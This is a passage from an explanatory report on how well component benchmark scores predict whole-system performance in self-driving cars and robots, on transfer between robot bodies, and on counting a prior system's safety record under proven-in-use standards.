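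One of the two main ways to give dangerous errors more weight is to measure how errors affect a planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* proposed a score for this, called PKL. A trained planner estimates the probability that the self-driving car will be in each 30 cm square at several moments over the next four seconds. PKL measures how much those probabilities change when the planner receives the detector's output instead of the true objects. It is zero if the detector is perfect, and missing a parked car in a distant car park hardly affects it. In scenes where PKL and the standard scores disagreed, people agreed with PKL 79 percent of the time.

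But a score that agrees with people's judgement may not predict how a car drives. Schreier and colleagues tested two simpler planner-based scores, which measure how far the planned path moves because of detection errors. Their correlations with the driving score were 0.784 and 0.703, lower than those of NDS and average precision, and their correlations with collisions were weaker still (0.770 and 0.653). One possible reason is that a one-metre shift in the planned path can be harmless on an empty road, while a 20 cm shift matters next to a cyclist. They did not test PKL, which might do better.

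The other way is to weight geometric errors by how dangerous they are. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighted score is higher for cautious cars that complete less of the route. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score based on whether the predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car, and whether it places the object's near side too far away. A car may hit a truck that its detector places two metres too far away, whereas an error of the same size in the other direction makes the car brake early. In closed-loop simulation, this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mean average precision.

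Liao and colleagues designed the score that came out best, so an independent test would be useful. But they also found that improving the component on the right measure improved the whole system. When they changed the training of the driving model SparseDrive to give more weight to the near side of each object, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent.

B's team should therefore choose its system score before its component score. If the team cares about contact with people, it should count contacts and delays separately, because in a combined score, quick deliveries would make up for bumping into people.

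### Recorded traffic does not react

Planners are components too, and companies often score them on recorded drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a four-second planned path against recorded traffic, while Bench2Drive lets the planner drive through simulated traffic that reacts. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove did not significantly predict driving performance. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score.

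NAVSIM's overall score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Among its parts, progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but avoidance of at-fault collisions had only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. All eight collision scores were between 97.8 and 99.5, too close together to distinguish the planners well. The planners came from different teams and differed in many ways at once, so this comparison is less controlled than swapping a single component.

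*iPad* (2025) compared saved copies of a single driving model and found that those with better collision scores on recorded drives tended to do worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this happened because recorded traffic, unlike real drivers, does not make room for a car that pulls out, so the score can penalise a manoeuvre that would have worked.

Errors can also grow or disappear once the system is driving. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation between recorded-data scores and simulated driving than earlier studies had reported. They improved the correlation by over 13 percent with a score based on the model's uncertainty, meant to pick out the moments when errors are likely to cause trouble. *Effort-Based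 Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a system in closed loop can also plan again and recover from an error. A test on recorded data gives the error the same weight whether or not the system would have recovered.

### Vision-language models as robot controllers

Detectors and planners at least have scores related to driving, but robot developers often start with a vision-language model, which is scored on tasks other than controlling a robot. They add a part that outputs movements and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work. This produces a *vision-language-action model*, and the original model is called its backbone.

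Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested whether better backbones make better robot controllers. They converted nine backbones into controllers in the same way, adding a small output network with less than 1 percent new parameters and then training the whole model on robot data. Each controller received one camera image and a written instruction. They withheld the robot's joint positions so that the controller could not learn to act from those alone.

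They then ran the controllers in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot does chains of five tabletop tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours. In SimplerEnv, it picks up or stacks objects after training on recordings of a real robot. The part of Libero they used has ten long tasks.

Pre-training helped. When the researchers trained one backbone, Qwen2.5VL-3B, from random weights, it completed an average of 1.4 of the five Calvin tasks instead of 3.9, and its SimplerEnv success rate fell from 48 to 16 percent. Two other backbones showed similar drops. A company that reuses a pre-trained model can therefore expect better performance than if it trained one from scratch.

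Choosing between pre-trained models was much harder. The researchers gave each backbone a general score, based mostly on tests of answering questions about images, and compared it with the controller's performance. The table shows their correlations alongside the one for lidar detectors, with rough confidence intervals from Fisher's transformation.

| Component and score | System result | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
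|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lidar detectors, NDS | CARLA driving score | 0.852 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 9 backbones, general score | Calvin | 0.839 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| 9 backbones, general score | SimplerEnv | −0.358 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| 9 backbones, general score | Libero | −0.194 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

The intervals for the two negative values both include zero, so they do not establish that better models lead to worse robot performance. But a developer who had seen only the Calvin result would have been far too confident in the component scores. Kosmos-2, the smallest backbone, came last of the nine in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv.

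The Calvin correlation of 0.839 may be less impressive than it looks. All six Qwen models beat the other three in Calvin, so much of the correlation could reflect a difference between families. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model came first. The general scores also came from different kinds of tests. The Qwen models had results on a wide set, but for the other three the researchers used narrower tests and used their judgement to lower the results.

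Noise in the system scores also pulls the correlation towards zero. Each SimplerEnv success rate comes from 96 trials, which gives a standard error of three to four percentage points, and the best and worst backbones are only 16 points apart. Chance variation in the trials could therefore hide some of the correlation.

A further experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole result. Zhang and colleagues tested seven versions of two Qwen backbones, with extra training on skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing at objects or judging distances. None of the seven beat its original as a controller. One version improved by 60 percent on its own test of questions about robot actions, but it completed 3.76 Calvin tasks per chain, compared with 3.86 before the extra training.

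The researchers traced much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. When they left it unchanged during robot training, the same backbone's Calvin result fell from 3.86 to 2.86. In another backbone, they first trained the encoder to predict a real robot's movements, and success in SimplerEnv rose from 28 to 46 percent even though the encoder was then left unchanged. A model can answer questions about a picture of a cup without representing exactly where a gripper should close on the handle, and question-answering tests do not measure whether it represents that location.

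All of these results come from simulators. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, compared backbones on real robots before choosing one for their system. They also compared ways of connecting the backbone to the part that generates movements. The table gives success rates from their tests.

| Backbone | Connection | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
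| PaliGemma2 (3.5 billion parameters in all) | Joined at every layer | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 (5 billion) | Joined at every layer | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (8.5 billion) | Joined at every layer | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| PaliGemma2 | Last layer only | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The smallest model was the only one that folded a shirt. But this is weak evidence about the backbones, as Ye and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the configurations differed in image resolution and Gemma 4 faced an easier version of the desk task, with objects in a limited range of positions. Their tests also typically used only 10 to 20 trials. Zero successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, and zero in 20 with a rate of up to 14 percent.

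The last row is more informative because it uses the same backbone as the first, PaliGemma2. Connecting it differently cut the system's success at picking fruit from 88 to 40 percent. No test of PaliGemma2 alone could have predicted that drop, since its starting weights were the same in both cases.

### The same model in a different harness

The test in the last row of that table is the reverse of the component-swap test, because engineers keep the component and change the system around it. In systems built on language models, the software around the model is called the *harness*. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

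ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's scores in two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models.

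Those are the best results in each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 98.6 percent in the other. Scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the setting. In the other harness, the lowest score was 96.7 percent, with reasoning set to "none". A developer who had tested only in the Standard harness would have overestimated how much the reasoning setting matters in the other.

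OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

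ARC Prize reports both scores because one measures how models compare under identical conditions and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing one model's score of the first kind with another's score of the second kind is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, which is still a large improvement.

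A buyer should ask which harness produced a model's score and how it differs from the one in their own product. If their software deletes old messages to save money, the 99.9 percent score does not predict how their product will perform.

### When a component's score is a usable guide

The detector scores predicted driving fairly well, but the backbone scores mostly failed to predict robot control. The main difference is probably what the scores measured. NDS measures the accuracy of the boxes that a detector draws around objects, and the planner receives those boxes. The general scores of vision-language models measure written answers, which the robot never uses, and further training changes the weights that produced those answers.

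A component's score is a usable guide to the performance of a system if:

- the score measures the output that the rest of the system uses
- nobody retrains or compresses the component after scoring it
- the planner or harness is the one that engineers used when they established the correlation
- the candidates' scores differ by much more than chance would explain
- the errors that lower the score are also the ones that do harm in the task.

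Some warning signs are visible before any test. If all candidates score above 97 percent, as the planners did on collisions, the score can no longer rank them. If a model's rank changes from one benchmark to the next, a high correlation on one of them may be luck. A correlation that depends on a gap between two families of models is little help in choosing within a family. Scores can also mislead within a single family. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which scores on recorded data predicted closed-loop failures well within one family of designs but not across families. Yet the saved copies in *iPad* came from a single model, and better collision scores went with worse closed-loop results.

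Even where all five conditions hold, the score is better for rejecting components than for accepting them. A vehicle whose network misses a third of pedestrians will perform badly whatever its planner does. But a network with an excellent average score may still miss a child who runs out in front of the vehicle, and a correlation over ordinary scenes cannot rule that out. To check for such failures, an assessor needs a list of the objects the network missed, sorted by how soon the vehicle would have reached each one.

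B's team cannot rely on a correlation that A's team measured to interpret the score from A, because B runs the same weights with a different planner and lower cameras. The team has to run the swap test in B, and the difficulty is finding enough versions of the network. If the measured correlation were 0.85, the team would need about 50 independent versions to put the lower end of the 95 percent interval at 0.75, and hardly any company has that many.

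An option that takes less work is to deliberately add errors to the perception output. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* did this to study its score. It randomly shifted or turned the true objects, deleted some and added false ones. B's team can do the same in a closed-loop simulator of pavements. It might add position errors of 10, 20 and 30 cm and count how often the robot touches somebody. If contacts begin to rise at 20 cm, the team can set a requirement for B and check the network against it, which is more useful than a correlation.

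Real errors are harder for a planner to handle than random ones, though, because they repeat from frame to frame and can't be averaged away. So the team should repeat the runs with errors that last a second or two, then run the handful of real networks it has to see whether their results match those predicted from the damaged ones.

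## Measuring what a trained model carries over to a different machine

A swap test can show whether a better network makes a better robot, but B's team also has to decide whether to start from A's network at all. The alternative is to train a new one on pavement recordings. Researchers call the benefit of starting from an existing model *transfer*, and they measure it in three ways:

- *Performance with no new training*, or zero-shot performance. Engineers install the model on the new machine as it is and count how often the machine succeeds.
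- *Performance after a fixed amount of new data.* They train the old model further on, say, 20 hours of recordings from the new machine, train a fresh model on the same 20 hours, and compare the two.
- *New data saved.* They choose a target score and compare how much new data each model needs to reach it.

Suppose B's team stages 200 encounters with pedestrians for each version of the network. B succeeds if it gets past without touching anyone or stopping needlessly. The invented results are:

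| New pavement recordings | Starting from A's network | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% |
| 20 hours | 88% | 70% |
| 50 hours | 91% | 82% |
| 100 hours | 93% | 91% |
| 200 hours | 95% | 95% |

With A's network and no new training, B succeeds in 62 percent of encounters. The zero scored by a network with random weights is a useless baseline, because such a network cannot drive anything. A fairer baseline would be a simple rule that stops the robot whenever its lidar detects something less than a metre ahead. If that rule succeeded in 55 percent of encounters, A's network would be ahead by 7 points, which could be due to chance with 200 encounters each.

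After 20 hours of new data, A's network is ahead by 18 points. To reach 91 percent, the team needs 50 hours of data with A's network and 100 hours without it, so reuse saves half the data. But if the company requires 95 percent before releasing B, the team needs 200 hours either way.

All these figures describe the same two networks, so a company that wants reuse to look valuable could quote the 20-hour row and leave out the last one. An assessor should ask for the whole table, or at least the row that matches the amount of data the team will have. Starting from the old model can also make the new one worse, which researchers call *negative transfer*. This would have happened to B if A's network had reached only 93 percent after 200 hours.

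The meaning of "no new training" depends on what the earlier training left out. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control model that works in new scenes without data from them. Its training had already included the type of robot it controls, so the result shows transfer to a new place, not to a new machine. Likewise, if A's network had trained on ten hours of recordings from a prototype of B, its 62 percent would not belong in the top row of the table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, asks researchers who compare methods to report how much data from the target robot each method used and how that robot differs physically from the original one.

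### How one model can control different machines

A car steers by turning its front wheels, while a small robot may steer by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. Engineers have several ways to make one model useful on both, and they can combine these methods.

The most modest approach is to share only the visual features, the numbers inside a network that describe an image, and train a new controller for each machine. R3M, for example, learned its features from first-person videos. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that these features improved robots' success at handling objects by over 20 percent compared with training from scratch, and by over 10 percent compared with features from general image models.

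Engineers can also give the model a common format for actions. Many models for robot arms output the next position and angle of the gripper, and software on each arm calculates how to move its joints. The command "5 cm forward, tilted 10 degrees" then makes sense for an arm with six joints or seven. For A and B, the common format could be a path, a list of points to pass through over the next three seconds. But some paths would still be possible for only one of the machines. B cannot cover 42 metres in three seconds, which is ordinary driving for A at 50 km/h, and A cannot turn on the spot.

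With a machine-specific format, the machines share most of the network, but each has its own output part. Octo, a model trained on recordings from many robots, can be fine-tuned to use new sensors and produce new kinds of action. A new output part starts untrained, though, so it needs data from the new machine.

Joint training means training one model on recordings from several robots at once, so that its weights capture what the robots have in common. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes other options, such as editing the images or training a model to predict how objects will move rather than copy one robot's commands.

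### Transfer from one robot to another

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), an early large test of joint training, combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot body and trained models on the mixture without any special mechanism for reducing the differences between bodies. One of these models, RT-1-X, beat the original method in four of five settings that had little data of their own. *Physical AI* notes that where a robot had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than RT-1, the version trained for that robot. The invented table for B shows the same pattern, with a large benefit at 20 hours and none at 200.

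More recent experiments have replaced the robot without collecting any data from the new one. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on recordings from a six-joint UR3 arm, using gripper positions as the action format, and then replaced that arm with a seven-joint Flexiv arm in the same scenes. Average success over six tasks was 63.9 percent on the old arm and 62.2 percent on the new one.

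All the success rates are multiples of one in 30, which suggests 30 trials per task, or 180 per arm. If so, the arms' totals differed by only three successes. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 8, so the experiment rules out a collapse in performance but not a moderate loss. The researchers also did not use the external camera for this test, which removed one way the arms could differ in the model's input images.

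*Robo-Harness K1* (2026) isolates the effect of the arm even more strictly. It left a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, unchanged and replaced only the software that connects the model to sensors and motors. The three simulated arms carried the same gripper, so differences between their results would come from the arms' joints. The study therefore can't show what happens when the gripper changes. Each combination of arm and task also had only 20 trials, and 15 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 51 to 91 percent.

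*π0.7* (2026) tested transfer between robots whose bodies differed more, again with no new training. Every method tested showed strong signs of transfer in rearranging objects when the target was a stationary two-armed robot. The model also adapted how it did the task to each body instead of repeating the first robot's movements. The researchers treated dexterous tasks such as folding laundry as a harder test.

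A robot can also learn from video of another robot without a record of the commands that robot received. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts both future video and the robot's actions. The target robot, AgiBot, had no training on the test tasks. Adding video of a different robot, YAM, and training the model only to predict the next part of that video raised AgiBot's average progress through those tasks from 38.3 to 55.4 percent. Video of people gave a smaller gain. The paper suggests that this is because both robots have two arms with simple pinching grippers. Because the score measures progress, a robot could do well by getting halfway through every task without finishing any.

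Data from other machines sometimes adds little. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes models trained on simulated recordings of several robots, then adapted to two real arms that were not in the simulation. The simulated recordings improved results by only 7 percent over data from the target arm alone. The researchers suspect that the simulated and real robots differed too much in their visual input and movement. The gain was larger when they added representations designed to match similar behaviour across robots.

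### Transfer from people to robots

Robot recordings are slow to make because a person usually has to operate the robot by remote control. Video of people working is much easier to get. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this video a robot can use. Most of the researchers work at Physical Intelligence, and they used the company's own model, π0.5.

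People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists repeated four household tasks, spending five hours on sorting eggs and three on each of the others. Software tracked their hands, and the researchers converted the movements to nearly the same format as the robot's gripper movements. They fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on the robot recordings alone. Each test included something shown only in the human recordings.

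| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task shows most clearly what carried over. The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it had never seen anyone sort them. With two cartons, 57 percent is close to chance. Human video taught the robot a sorting rule, which it followed using the picking and placing skill it already had.

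The paper's main text does not give the number of trials. If the first two rows came from 20 trials each, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain on the spice rack but could explain the gain on the dresser.

Human video helped only when the model's robot data before fine-tuning had been varied enough. The researchers repeated the tests with models that had seen less variety. Models with none of the variety, or a quarter of it, gained nothing from human video. On the dresser task, models with half the variety also gained nothing, and human video may have made them worse. The gains appeared in models trained on three quarters or more, and they grew when the earlier training included other kinds of robot. A company whose model was trained on less varied data therefore cannot expect the results in the table.

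*EgoWAM* (2026) describes how training on recordings of people can make a robot perform worse. A model that learns to copy people's movements directly may pick up motions that the robot's body cannot perform. The same output part handles what the model learns about objects and about human arms, and the model has trouble separating the two. The researchers got more consistent transfer by training the model to predict how the scene would change. Kareer and colleagues did see gains from training on human movements, but they started from a model already trained on a very broad range of robot data, which may explain the difference.

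Recordings from the target robot were still the best source of data. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing a table, data from the target robot gave 65 percent, compared with 25 percent for human data alone. Kareer and colleagues also spent about seven and a half hours collecting 400 demonstrations of that task on a different robot arm. Like human video, these demonstrations improved on the baseline but did not match data from the target robot.

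### Tesla's cars and the Optimus robot

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would need transfer from people and perhaps from cars. On its second-quarter earnings call, Tesla (2026) said that Optimus follows the same "end-to-end strategy" as Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driving software. In both, one learned system turns camera images into control commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, added that the team that produced FSD also works on Optimus. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its report to shareholders, says that one training computer, Cortex 2, supports software for both cars and humanoid robots. These similar descriptions can give the impression that Optimus and the cars run the same vision model, but the update does not mention a shared one.

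Two networks can come from the same strategy, team and training computer and share no weights. In the inventory, they would count as "only similar". Elluswamy made a stronger claim about the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, saying that the same V15 models that power the Model Y will work in it. Tesla has still been testing production Cybercabs on public roads and giving employees rides before adding the car to its robotaxi fleet.

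Moving driving software between two cars can change it, even when both cars drive on the same roads. Tesla's older cars have a computer called AI3, while newer ones have AI4 and different cameras. To bring version 14 of FSD to the older cars, Tesla "distilled" its driving behaviour into a version for their cameras and computer. Distillation usually means training one network to imitate another, so the result counts as a new component.

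Optimus differs from the cars much more. A car's software controls steering, acceleration and braking, while Optimus has to balance, walk and use two hands that Tesla wants to be at least as dexterous as a person's. The hands are still the hardest part of the design, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, a trade-press report on the third-quarter call. Tesla also plans to give Optimus a new chip, AI5, next year.

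The largest difference may be in the training data. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but Optimus has no such fleet to learn from, which Elon Musk called "a big difference" on the third-quarter call. To collect training data for Optimus, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks at an Optimus Academy. The first robots off the production line will go there.

Elluswamy had earlier been more optimistic, saying that Tesla's factory workers are a "broad fleet of humans" who supply data for Optimus much as drivers do for FSD. But a car driven by a person records data from its own cameras and steering, whereas factory recordings show human hands, which differ from Optimus's. The recordings therefore raise the problems that Kareer and colleagues and the EgoWAM researchers studied. Elluswamy expects practice by the robots themselves to close what he called "minor"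 gaps between human and robot bodies. Optimus has several fingers on each hand, so it may be able to use human movements more directly than a pinching gripper can, but Tesla would have to measure the gaps to know how minor they are.

Some transfer from Tesla's cars to Optimus is plausible, since both have to recognise people and judge distances from camera images. Tesla would have to measure it on the robot, because a good driving record doesn't show how much carries over. It could train two versions of Optimus on the same robot data, one starting from the driving network's weights and one without them, and publish both sets of scores.

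### Waymo's change of generation

Waymo's move from its fifth-generation driving system to its sixth is a smaller step because the task is still to drive passengers around cities, but the sensors changed a great deal. The new system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, citing Electrek. Waymo (2026) claims that the new 17-megapixel cameras outperform the old set with fewer than half as many. The company also changed how the lidar lights up a scene and processes the data, and wrote new radar algorithms.

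In Waymo's account, mainly experience carried over. Waymo (2024) said that lessons from the whole fleet, including cars with older hardware, "drastically" reduced the miles it needed to train and validate the models that drive the new cars, but it did not say how many miles of new data this saved. The company also expected to start driving without a person behind the wheel "in about half the time", presumably compared with the previous generation. Driverless operation began in early 2026, about a year and a half after that announcement.

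Besides using the older record, Waymo tested the new hardware at every level from single components to the whole system, on closed courses, on public roads and in simulation. By August 2024 the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. The first passengers in driverless operation were employees and their guests. Waymo later began putting the sixth-generation system into a second vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Although the driving system was of the same generation, the vehicle was different, so Waymo again had a specialist on board to supervise.

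The 2026 announcement describes the sixth generation as the product of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Cars with earlier hardware must have driven those miles, because the new system was only then starting to drive without a person. The miles can be a good reason to expect the new system to do well, but they don't measure its performance.

Neither announcement gives crash figures for the sixth generation. To compare the generations, an assessor needs crashes and miles for each one, because a total for the whole fleet can hide a difference between them. Suppose the older cars drive 9 million miles with 9 crashes, and the newer ones drive 1 million miles with 3. The fleet's rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles, close to the older cars' rate of 1, while the newer cars' rate is 3. If crash reports name the vehicle model, the assessor can sort crashes by generation, but still needs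 the miles for each model. Driving conditions have to be comparable too, since Waymo intends to take the new system into harsher winter weather.

### What B can inherit and what it has to prove

Knowledge of objects and of what a task requires seems to carry over best. Video of people helped a robot handle kitchen tools missing from its own recordings, and taught it to sort eggs. For B, this is a reason to expect that A's network will recognise most pedestrians, bicycles and dogs after a modest amount of training on pavement images.

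The ability to follow instructions also carries over, but less completely. π0.5 can work in two stages, first choosing the next step in words and then moving the arms. When Kareer and colleagues used human video to train only the first stage, the robot sometimes carried out correct instructions wrongly. When told to pick up a spice bottle, for example, it reached for bottles already on the tray. When they trained only the second stage, the first stage kept generating instructions to pick up a bottle the robot was already holding. Training both stages on human video gave the best results.

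The case that contact skills carry over is weaker. Kareer and colleagues left the opening and closing of the hand out of the human data because it is hard to measure from video, so the robot learned to grip entirely from robot recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that movements that look alike can have different effects when a different body makes contact. A's records contain almost nothing about gentle contact with people, because a car is supposed to avoid touching pedestrians at all, so B's team has to measure for itself how hard the robot pushes when its front meets a leg and how quickly it backs off.

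Timing also has to be retested on B, because the same action can require different timing on another body and B's frames arrive half as often as A's. Zhu and colleagues' detector lost much of its score because of a mismatch in frame timing. The team should measure the whole delay on B, from a person stepping out to the wheels stopping.

Carryover is hardest to show for rare hazards, because the experiments on robots measured success at ordinary tasks. Even if B touched no one in 200 staged encounters, its true rate of contact could still be about 1 encounter in 67. A also never met some of B's hazards, such as a dog's lead stretched across the pavement. If B's team can make only 20 hours of new recordings, it should spend few of them on people walking past in daylight and most on close crowds, low obstacles and staged versions of situations A never met.

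## Deciding how much of the old system's record counts for the new one

B's team can stage a few hundred encounters before launch, while A has driven for years and met rare hazards that nobody would think to stage. The company would like to add A's record to B's test results. Industrial standards have rules for this, but applying them tends to mean accepting the whole record or none of it. Statisticians have developed ways to give it partial weight.

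### The rules in use

Engineers use the term *proven in use* for the argument that a component or system is dependable because it has already operated without failure. The best-known rules for such arguments are in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the argument is useful when a company wants to install an instrument that it knows well but nobody has assessed under the standard.

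Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, read the conditions as requiring a record from an identical system under identical conditions of use. The standard's wording is looser in places. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* cites a clause that requires the earlier conditions to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, with analysis and tests to cover any difference. According to a critique published by RVS, a German system-safety group, the standard requires only "sufficiently similar" use for software. In its example, a program with half a million error-free hours moves to a machine with new peripheral chips and drivers. RVS objects that the old record would count under the standard without proof that the new drivers behave like the old ones. A later specification from IEC (2016), the standard's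 publisher, sets requirements for calling existing software proven in use, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, has its own proven-in-use argument. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, carmakers use the same arithmetic as engineers working under IEC 61508, but for a narrower purpose. Under IEC 61508, engineers use the arithmetic to argue that a component is sufficiently free of design faults.

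Railways and medical regulators compare the new system with an existing one instead of examining one component's record. French railway law requires any change to leave the system "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what it was before. In the United States, a company can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

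An assessor who accepts that two systems are similar or equivalent still has to decide how much weight to give that judgement once test results arrive. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that none of these rules determines that weight.

### Strictness and waste

The case for strict rules rests on accidents that happened despite a good record. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first incident. Two of the software faults responsible had been there from the start. One appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, which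 took practice. The earlier hours were therefore weak evidence of how the unchanged machine would behave with faster typists.

Another example is Ariane 5, whose reused software failed because the new rocket gained horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4. Ariane 4 flew 116 times up to 2003, and even if the software had worked perfectly every time, none of those flights could have exposed the fault.

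Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component's record counts only if the component ran in conditions typical of its intended use and its owner recorded every failure and every hour of operation. They also say that a component with a fixed bug usually counts as a different component. This rule is demanding for a robotaxi because, if A's team updates the software every month, A's years of driving consist of a few weeks on the current version and many short records of earlier ones.

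Salako and colleagues object that the strict reading throws away useful evidence. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of what the new system will do, but it is still relevant, though less so, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Losing this evidence matters most where failures must be extremely rare, because no company can run enough tests to replace it.

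In both accidents, conditions had changed in a way that nobody had taken into account, so neither shows that an older record is worthless. The strict rule of giving the record no credit is hard to justify once a company has listed the differences and checked them, but it is safer if nobody has made such a list.

### How far failure-free testing gets on its own

Suppose a system has a pfd of p, and each test is an independent draw from the situations it will meet in use. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is:

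(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 passes are only weak evidence that its pfd is lower than that. Statisticians call this chance the *likelihood* of the result. It drops below 5 percent at 299 tests, so if a system passes all 299, an assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that its pfd is below 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that the pfd is below some small value p takes about 3/p tests without a failure.

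The same shortcut works for hours. SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so showing that a system meets that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, six times what the Therac-25 had. EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling, recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with at least two years' experience and detailed records of even minor changes. A million failure-free hours can only show a rate below about three failures per million hours. SIL 3 requires a rate at least 30 times lower, so a SIL 3 claim needs other evidence as well as the hours.

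Self-driving cars would need an impractical amount of test driving. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality, according to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Under the strict rule, the company would have to start again from zero with every new version of the software.

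A failed test increases the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe an assessor who initially considers every probability of failure on demand equally likely and wants a 99 percent chance that the next 46 demands will succeed. The assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to 9,229, on the cautious assumption that fixing the fault made the software no more reliable. Restarting the count from zero after the fix is more lenient, because it ignores the failure.

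The formula also depends on the tests being independent and representative. For example, 200 encounters staged on the same pavement in sunny weather are closer to one test repeated than to 200 independent tests.

### Stating only the beliefs that can be defended

Bayesian inference can combine test results with earlier evidence. The assessor first writes down a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible value of the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). After the tests, the assessor multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the results at that pfd, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the assessor's updated beliefs.

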